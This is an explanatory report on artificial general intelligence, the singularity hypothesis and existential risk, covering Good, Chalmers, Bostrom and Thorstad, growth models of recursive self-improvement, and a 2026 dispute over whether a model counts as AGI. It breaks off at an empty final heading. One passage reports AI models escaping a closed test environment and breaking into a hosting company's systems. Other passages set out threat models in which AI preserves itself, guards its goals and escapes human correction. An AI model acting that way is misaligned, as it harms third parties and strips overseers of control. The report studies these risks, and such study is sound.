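# Artificial general intelligence and the singularity: ethical quandaries and existential risk

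## What general AI, superintelligence, singularity and existential risk mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do, at about human level or better. Many writers on the ethics of technology think that AGI could lead to something far more capable than any person, and that this could end humanity or take away its control over its future. The modern version of this idea comes from a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He inferred that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided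 it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

Accounts of Good's argument sometimes omit that proviso. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, which Vincent Müller revised in 2026, quotes it in full. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ends his quotation just before it, and Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, makes the point about the last invention without it. Both philosophers take the danger seriously, and Chalmers lists the end of the human race among the possible results. But most of the ethical questions start from the proviso, because people can stop inventing only if they can control the machine that takes over the work, and Good's passage does not show that they can.

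### The history of the idea

The fear of machines taking over is older than computers. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 imagined machines holding "supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to take control eventually. Good later proposed a mechanism by which this could happen.

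Chalmers traces the separate history of the word "singularity". In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article and gave it a wider audience in 1993 with "The Coming Technological Singularity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil made it popular with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

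Kurzweil argued that computing power had doubled about every two years since 1970, and he expected the trend to produce the singularity by 2045. Müller's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes a weakness in this argument, which is that processing power is not the same as intelligence, but adds that computing power has grown faster since about 2010 than Kurzweil predicted. Predicted dates in this literature have a poor record. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Vinge's window for greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030, is still open. Chalmers, who collected these predictions, wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

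Chalmers also complained that the discussion had mostly taken place outside universities, in internet forums, popular books and workshops. He restated Good's reasoning as an argument with numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then described in detail how such machines might come about and what they would mean for humanity. Much of the vocabulary people now use for the subject is Bostrom's.

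### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singularity

Bostrom (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in "virtually all domains of interest", and Vold and Harris adopt this definition. Chalmers instead defines it as an intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Both definitions assume that intelligence is comparable across very different systems, and Chalmers grants that someone might deny this. He also stipulates, for the purposes of the argument, that intelligence is a matter of behavior alone, so a superintelligence need not be conscious or hate anyone. Vold and Harris think that films have misled the public about this by showing conscious machines that decide to destroy humans.

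An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. The singularity is the break in history that this rise would bring, after which people would find events hard to predict or control. Many authors treat the two as the same. Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean the explosion itself. He distinguishes this from a looser sense, which covers any technological change so fast that its consequences become unpredictable, and from a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

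The strict use rests on a simple sum. Suppose that chip designers need two years of work to double computing speed, and that the designers are programs running on the chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but he thinks the same dynamic could still take machines far beyond human capacity in a fairly short time. The definitions leave open whether improvement would compound like this.

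### When is an AI general? The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

AGI is the least settled of these terms, and whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition. Vold and Harris describe general intelligence as the ability to use the same core set of cognitive resources for a wide range of tasks. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, gives a much stricter definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It requires that a system can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra arguably met the looser definition but fell short of the stricter one.

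OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).

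They have a case under the loose definition. OpenAI says this one model, Astra, can format a legal contract, lay out a printed circuit board, build a 3D game and draft a tax return, and that it helped improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers. These are the company's own examples, and Axios cautions that it remains to be seen how well Astra does this work in practice without critical errors. Even so, the claim is hard to reject under a definition that requires only one set of resources and a wide range of tasks.

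The strict definition is harder to satisfy. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize tested Astra in two "harnesses", the software that feeds a model its observations and manages its memory. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% there, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with it, and no reasoning setting scored below 96.7%.

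The disagreement about memory was already under way. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar change of harness for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A person playing the games does not forget her reasoning after every move, so a model that loses its reasoning plays under a handicap. But only a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and the comparison that spread in September did not use one. It set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* identifies as scores from two different harnesses. On the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

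ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to claim that Astra is AGI. Astra did very well on the efficiency part of ARC Prize's own definition of AGI, using fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter. But the "any skill a human can" part remains unproven, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and so test little of what people can learn. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness too.

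The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected Huang's announcement within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his objection that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Before Astra's release, Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which he regards as the historical core of the concept of AGI. But in a first reaction quoted by the Physics Forums member gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus found Astra impressive and said that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance.

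Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI is here, accuses Marcus of changing his standard for it. He helped to develop one published definition, then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. The complaint has some force, though Huang never set a standard at all. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general.

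Whether a system is called "AGI" matters less to the ethics than headlines suggest. Arguments about extinction depend on particular abilities, above all the ability to improve AI and the ability to resist human correction, and the label does not change how much of either Astra has. The label does matter when it has consequences, as in a law or contract that takes effect when "AGI" arrives. Such a law or contract means little until it specifies a test for AGI.

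### Existential risk, narrow and wide

In the narrow sense, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction. Bostrom, who introduced the concept in 2002, defines it more widely, as the risk of a disaster that would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically and permanently damage its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition covers three outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilization from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes.

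Writers disagree about which sense to use. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report Ord's wide sense but recommend the narrow one for AI, reasoning that debates about AI are mostly about extinction. Vold and Harris looked for authors who restrict the term to extinction and found only one, though they note that two other publications call this definition the most common. In either sense, a large pandemic can be a global catastrophe without being an existential one, if humanity recovers and later generations live much as they would have otherwise.

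The difference matters more for AI than for an asteroid. If AI systems came to run the economy and the state, people might live on in comfort but never again be able to change the course of events. This would not be an existential catastrophe in the narrow sense, because nobody would have died, but it very likely would be in the wide sense, because humanity would have permanently lost the power to shape its future. If machines instead killed every human and built a thriving civilization of their own, that would be the worst possible case in the narrow sense. Bostrom's wording is less clear here, since the machines are arguably "Earth-originating intelligent life" themselves. He probably did not intend that reading, because his next sentence refers to the destruction of humanity's future, but his definition still depends on a judgment about whose future counts. From here on, this report uses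 "existential risk" in the wide sense and "extinction" for arguments that concern only extinction.

### Two pathways to catastrophe

Swoboda and colleagues separate two ways in which AI could bring about extinction, and the same division works for existential risk in general.

One pathway to existential catastrophe is that people misuse AI or an accident with it gets out of control. The main worry is weapons of mass destruction. In a 2022 demonstration, researchers used an AI system meant for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than known chemical weapons. Language models add to the danger by giving people without training access to expert knowledge about pathogens. The AI involved can be quite limited, because any harmful purpose comes from a human.

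On the other pathway, AI systems pursue goals of their own that conflict with human interests. The result is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or steer the systems. This scenario usually assumes AGI or superintelligence. It also relies on two claims that Bostrom named. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The proposed remedy is alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behavior fit what people intend or value.

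Researchers use the word "accident" differently. Swoboda and colleagues group accidents with misuse, while Vold and Harris use "accidental risks" for cases where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, which includes the whole argument about uncontrollable AI. It is safer to classify cases by whose goals drive the harm, though some events are still hard to place. In July 2026, it was disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This could be described as a failed precaution or as a small case of systems pursuing their own goals. The two pathways also don't cover every risk. Vold and Harris add arms races between states, and other authors describe an accumulative risk that builds up through many smaller harms.

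AI with goals of its own is the main subject here. Swoboda and colleagues call it the more prominent concern in the literature. Vold and Harris give a better reason to focus on it, because they point out that this kind of risk is new with AI. Misuse and arms races have much in common with problems that nuclear weapons already raised.

### Which questions are ethical ones

Müller (2020) proposes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that something is a problem for AI ethics only if we do not readily know what the right thing to do is. This test excludes dangers such as theft or killing with the help of AI, because everyone knows that they are wrong, but it includes the question of whether such acts are permissible under certain circumstances. His revised entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the test and gives fraud and murder as examples of what it excludes.

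By this standard, the extinction of humanity by AI is not an ethical problem. Nearly everyone condemns it, and a company that knew its next model would kill everybody would already know that it should stop. A danger can fail this test and still be important. Müller calls technical work on AI safety highly important for society but keeps it distinct from ethics. The word "we" in the test obscures a lot of disagreement, since people who agree that extinction is terrible can disagree about how terrible it is and why. Those disagreements support the test, because it counts them as ethical problems.

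The ethical quandaries arise when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to gain. Chalmers counts a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and Müller points out that both too much and too little caution have drawbacks. Whether anyone should take the risk, and when, depends partly on facts, namely whether AI could improve itself into superintelligence and whether the result would act against people. It also depends on how much weight to give a danger whose probability nobody can measure.

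Another question is who has the right to decide whether to build a superintelligence. A company that builds one exposes everyone on Earth to the risk, including people who never agreed to it and may never share in the profits.

How bad extinction would be depends partly on how we value people who do not exist yet. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so extinction is bad mainly because of what it does to the people alive at the time. On an impersonal view, the value of possible future lives counts even if those people never come to exist, which makes the loss vastly larger. Which view is right greatly affects how much present people should give up to lower the risk. Some critics object to the whole inquiry because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI does today, and this objection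 also needs an answer.

The last question is what people would owe the machines. If an AI system has moral status, meaning that its interests count for its own sake, then keeping it under control may wrong it. It is also unclear whether making the docile machine Good hoped for would be morally permissible.

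## Whether AI could improve itself into superintelligence

Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Few later writers have been so sure. A machine could improve itself only a little, or so slowly that people would have decades to respond. Most of the dispute is therefore about how much harder improvements become to find once the easy ones are gone, and whether better machines can make up for this.

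### The argument in premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. His argument then runs as follows:

1. AI will exist before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
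4. So AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters can be circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motives. People might lose interest in building AI+ or ban it, and AI+ might decline to build a successor, perhaps because its designers made it that way. Chalmers does not count everything that could stop a singularity as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be almost empty. His argument therefore fails if machines lack the ability to build better machines, since that is not a defeater.

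Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine that obeys physical laws, so people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose hold that no computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that the AI need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. He conceded in 2010 that every route to AI had proved harder than its pioneers expected. Today people disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra has already reached human level, so the premise that such AI will exist is no longer the one that most needs defending.

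The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method that produces AI is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers gives sexual reproduction as an example of a method that is not extendible, since it creates human-level intelligence but better sex does not create geniuses. Similarly, a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, which produced today's leading systems, is extendible because engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. The step could still fail if humans are close to the maximum possible intelligence, but it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped just there.

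The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument, which Chalmers restates as a mathematical induction. If people create a first AI+ that is more intelligent than they are by some ratio, and every system can create a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, the series will eventually reach superintelligence. The argument requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

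This thesis matters a great deal because machines could keep improving their successors forever and still gain little intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence passes a thousand times its starting level after 73 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

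Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one class of systems, for perhaps a hundred generations. He offers little direct evidence for it. He says that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can lead to a large difference in what they design, between "a computer and nothing of importance". He accepts that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle, but adds that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. He thinks that if anything prevents a singularity, it will most likely be a motivational obstacle, but he doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely.

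### Four kinds of growth

The kind of growth matters, though writers on the subject often call any fast growth "exponential". Linear growth adds a fixed amount each year. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 2 a year takes almost 50,000 years to grow a thousandfold. Exponential growth adds a fixed percentage, so a quantity that grows by 2% a year takes only about 350 years, and one that doubles every two years takes about twenty. The philosopher David Thorstad gives these exponential figures in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) and points out that most authors mean something faster when they write about an intelligence explosion.

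They usually mean hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the quantity reaches infinity on a definite date. The ever-faster doublings of the chip designers in the previous section are an example.

Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then levels off as it nears a ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000, a quantity grows at 99% of its unrestricted rate when it is at 10, 50% at 500, and 1% at 990. World population shows how easy it is to mistake one curve for another. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. As Thorstad notes, demographers now expect it to flatten at around 11 billion by 2100.

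Bostrom's 2014 model of an intelligence explosion is hyperbolic. It takes the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimization power, and divides it by the difficulty of improving the system, which he calls recalcitrance. The result is the rate at which intelligence grows. Effort rises as the system becomes able to work on itself, and Bostrom also lets the difficulty fall in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence. If I is intelligence and c is a constant amount of effort from people, the equation is:

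dI/dt = (c + I) · I

Thorstad reports that intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. These figures follow from the equation if the system starts by contributing as much effort as the people do (I = c) and people working alone would double its intelligence every 18 months (c = ln 2/18 per month). The solution is then I/(c + I) = ½ · e^(ct). I becomes infinite when the right-hand side reaches 1, after ln 2/c, or 18 months.

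The infinite result only means that the model stops applying before that point. The important assumption is that difficulty falls. If difficulty stayed constant, the model would give only exponential growth, even if the system worked on itself the whole time.

### When research feeds on itself

Economists have a standard model of research that builds on earlier research, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. A common form of it is:

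dA/dt = A^φ · L^λ

A is the level of technology. For AI, this is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power developers need to train a system of a given ability. On one simple measure, efficiency improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. L is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ measures how much additional labor helps, and it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress, and it is low when researchers have already found the easy ideas.

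With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate rises over time only if φ is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more research effort. If AI does the research and the supply of AI labor grows in proportion to A, setting L equal to A gives dA/dt = A^(φ + λ). The growth rate is then A^(φ + λ − 1), which rises with A only if φ + λ is above 1.

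For example, suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year. If φ is 0.2 and λ is 0.5, their sum is 0.7 and the growth rate is 0.3 · A^(−0.3), which falls to under 4% a year by the time technology has improved a thousandfold. If φ is 0.6 and λ is 0.7, their sum is 1.3 and the growth rate is 0.3 · A^0.3, which rises to almost 240% a year after the same improvement.

| φ + λ | First doubling | Thousandfold | Infinity |
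|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6 years | 77 years | never |
| 1.0 | 2.3 years | 23 years | never |
| 1.3 | 2.1 years | 9.7 years | 11.1 years |

The first doublings differ by only about six months, although growth later fizzles out on one path and explodes on another. Someone with only noisy data from the early years could hardly tell which path they were on.

The assumption that AI labor grows in proportion to A is open to dispute. It is based on the idea that an algorithm that needs half the computing power lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But a thousand copies of one program share the same training and blind spots, so they may achieve much less than a thousand different people. However, every copy is as good as the original, whereas a company that hires a thousand more people usually has to accept less able ones.

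Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with what they call the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They measure each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, and multiply the links together. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms makes systems 0.5% more capable, and a 1% increase in capability makes systems find improvements 0.8% faster. The loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and progress accelerates by itself only if φ is above 0.6.

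Contrary to Good's argument, an AI could take over all the research without causing an explosion, because the feedback loop might be too weak to offset the growing difficulty of the work. The elasticities can also change over time. If they fall, an acceleration that sustains itself for a while proves temporary.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful notion and that machines may approach the human level. He still thinks the singularity hypothesis fails, because it assumes that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

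One of his five reasons concerns the burden of proof. Growth of this kind is so unusual that the claim starts with a low probability, so its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence. That seems right for Bostrom's scenario, in which growth reaches infinity in 18 months. The argument is weaker against a prediction of very fast growth for a few years, because short periods of rapid growth are common.

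His most important reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the slow fish near the surface go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s, fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by using far more money and labor.

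This evidence is strong, but it partly supports both sides. Chips kept improving exponentially because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. In an intelligence explosion, the AI itself would supply the extra effort. Thorstad replies that the problem itself makes ideas run out, whoever works on it, and that even a small decline in productivity compounds into a large one over many cycles. He is right about both, but the economists' equation already includes the compounding. A φ below 1 means that each researcher's contribution to the growth rate shrinks as technology advances, yet growth still accelerates if λ is large enough. So diminishing returns do not settle the question without an estimate of how much AI labor adds.

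He also expects bottlenecks. If an algorithm spends nine-tenths of its time on parts that engineers can speed up and one-tenth on parts they cannot, it can become at most ten times faster. The same holds for research that has to wait for people to mine materials, build factories or generate power. This is a good argument against an intelligence explosion within days, but it leaves room for a tenfold acceleration, which would fit ten years of AI progress into one.

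Self-improvement also faces physical limits. The best chips already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, more power would overheat them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he thinks foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+. Physics certainly limits how intelligent AI can become, but neither philosopher gives a reason to think that limit is anywhere near human level.

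The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. Transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but Thorstad doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay on the philosophical assumptions of AI companies, quotes a similar statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it".

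But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players' Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had already warned that an argument for an explosion that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one. The same is true of arguments against an explosion. Altman combines his logarithm with the claim that the economic value of linear gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. People need to know what the machines could do, and they can learn little about that from a curve on an arbitrary scale.

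Thorstad is more persuasive when he examines the arguments on the other side. He objects that Chalmers's Turing example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy improvements, so it cannot show that returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Using the example this way also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. And Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, so they are poor evidence that designers create better designers.

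Thorstad examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting AI to become easy to improve. Some are plausible but modest. A machine could absorb the whole Library of Congress, for example, but humanity already has that knowledge and has made only limited progress with it. Others restate the hope that a single clever insight into software will suffice. Bostrom's main historical evidence is the claim that computer systems doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would imply that they get easier to improve as they advance. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, as the eighteenfold figure shows, and that more transistors do not increase intelligence proportionately. Without this evidence, the model that reaches infinity in 18 months loses its empirical basis. Thorstad's answer does not show that AI research has a low φ, though, since progress in chips and algorithms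 may follow different rules.

### A weaker hypothesis

Most of these objections are stronger against sustained growth than against a short period of very fast progress. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought and a co-author use this difference to answer the skeptics. They separate a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which predicts rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research but needs less ambitious growth assumptions. They argue that the weak hypothesis is much better supported and nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong hypothesis, using data on machine learning progress and a mathematical model of the conditions under which strong growth would occur.

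*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

Thorstad questions whether the weak hypothesis is almost as worrying as a full explosion. He thinks that anyone who argues for existential risk without a full explosion has more to prove. If superintelligence arrives slowly, rival projects can catch up and people have time to react, so one system is less likely to dominate the world. If the system is less powerful, someone has to show how it could destroy humanity. He considers this very hard to show, given that even the malicious use of every nuclear weapon would probably not be enough. If the danger is further away, present research may be of little use by the time it comes, so it may make sense to leave the problem to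 later, richer generations.

The third consideration has weakened since he wrote, because AI systems already help with AI research. The other two are serious, but "slowly" could mean many different speeds. A tenfold acceleration is slow compared with Bostrom's model, but a regulator who now has a year to study a new kind of system would have only about five weeks. For people trying to keep control, the speed of AI progress relative to their own institutions probably matters more than whether the growth eventually stops. The weak hypothesis is therefore worrying enough that the ethical questions still matter, though it does not by itself support the idea of a single machine that surpasses everyone overnight.

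### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the assumption, made in everything so far, that intelligence is something machines can have more or less of. In a September 2026 open letter to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a public debate on AI, Pinker argues that people who fear superintelligence imagine a single scale of mental power that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is instead a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

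Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in a sense everybody understands, and that he needs nothing more philosophical. As evidence for a common factor, he notes that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that psychologists have found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explains about 80% of the variation in systems' scores on any given benchmark, from grammar to software engineering. He grants that today's systems are uneven, but expects continued improvement to eventually lift even their weakest abilities above human level.

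Alexander's best analogy comes from a 2017 spoof paper, which claims to prove that machines can never be larger than humans because size is not a single quantity. A snake is long but thin, and a short, fat person may count as bigger or smaller than a tall, thin one. But a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. Alexander concludes that words like "big" and "intelligent" are vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones.

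He also points out that Pinker doubted earlier language models would improve as much as they did, and that later models solved the problems Pinker and Gary Marcus had used as examples. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, which relays a report from The Decoder, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. He still thinks that people exaggerate the risk of extinction and that they should worry about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints.

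Alexander is right that machines can be more intelligent than people, but the growth models also require a measure of how much more intelligent. A cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person, but how many times bigger depends on whether we measure length or weight. Similarly, a common factor allows us to rank systems but doesn't define "10% more intelligent". *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes a related criticism of forecasts that describe successive models as a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a high schooler. Such a forecast can extend a straight line only if school grades are separated along a single dimension.

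Another essay, *Infinite midwit*, disputes the common factor itself. It argues that tests correlate because they all contain problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers. Problems such as how to live a good life require a different ability, which no test measures and which does not improve as someone gets better at testable problems. The essay takes the lifelessness of AI prose as a sign of this gap. If that is correct, AI could become superhuman at every task that can be scored and remain mediocre at the rest.

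Chalmers had anticipated this kind of objection and offered a version of his argument that leaves out intelligence. It requires an ability, G, such that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more of it. Programming skill is a candidate for G. The argument also requires a second ability, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises enough. G then grows explosively, and H rises with it. The same machine need not have both abilities, as long as machines with more G can build machines with more H.

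It is then more useful to ask which abilities would improve together. Scientific skill might well follow from programming skill, while wisdom or happiness might not. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as optimizing AI research benchmarks, from "broad" ones that affect the rest of the economy. An intelligence explosion confined to narrow abilities could leave the world outside the laboratory almost unchanged. But the argument from extinction risk depends on abilities such as hacking, planning and persuasion, which are closer than wisdom to the problems with checkable results that AI already handles well.

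Pinker's point about experiment still applies to the reformulation. Even a brilliant researcher has to test ideas, which in AI research means running them on many chips. If chips are scarce, more intelligence may only produce more ideas waiting to be tested.

### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the feedback loop. The lead author works at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and most of his co-authors are university economists. They estimate how much the productivity of AI research rises with each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. By their calculation, progress would accelerate on its own if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase since companies introduced coding agents is 9% per point.

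On this estimate, AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, which agrees with Thorstad's skepticism about the present. But the estimate also puts the loop more than halfway to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the effect has grown recently, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

Neither number deserves much confidence, and the paper describes the uncertainty in both its data and its model as vast. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers with their work. Engineers who write code faster do not necessarily make discoveries faster, particularly if they have to wait for an experiment to run. The index is also a single scale of the kind that Pinker distrusts, and spacing its points differently would change both percentages, though the comparison between them could still hold.

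The loop could also weaken as other inputs run short. Researchers need good data, and they need computing power for experiments, for running the AI that assists them and for training the next system. Humans could become the bottleneck if AI takes over most of the research but lacks the "taste" to choose promising ideas. Past progress in algorithms has depended on growing computing power, and electricity or capital may limit that growth. However, more capable AI earns money that can pay for chips and data. This larger loop through the whole economy would probably be slower than the one inside the laboratory, because it requires building power stations.

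Waiting for an obvious acceleration would be a poor way to detect the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models recursive feedback against the increasing difficulty of research, finds that a system can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up. In the table above, the exploding and fizzling paths look almost the same in the early years. Research can also be very fast without being self-amplifying, because it was productive to begin with, so a run of impressive models does not prove that an explosion has begun.

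*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also covers several organizations that learn from one another. Improvements that spread between them can make the field as a whole self-amplifying even if no single organization is. A company could then truthfully report that its own AI does not improve itself fast enough to take off, while still being part of a field-wide acceleration.

Outsiders lack much of the data they would need to check this. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They think companies could share these figures without revealing too much. The figures would show whether the 9% is rising towards the 15%, which matters more for deciding whether to continue than any single model announcement.

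## Whether a superintelligence would act against humanity

An AI could become far more intelligent than any person and still do nothing but help people. Writers who fear otherwise usually rely on four premises, which Vold and Harris and Swoboda and colleagues set out in slightly different ways:

1. People find it hard to give an AI a goal that matches what they really want.
2. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so a very intelligent AI could keep a bad one.
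3. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to survive, to gain resources and to keep that goal from changing.
4. An AI far more capable than people would win a conflict with them.

### A short waiting list

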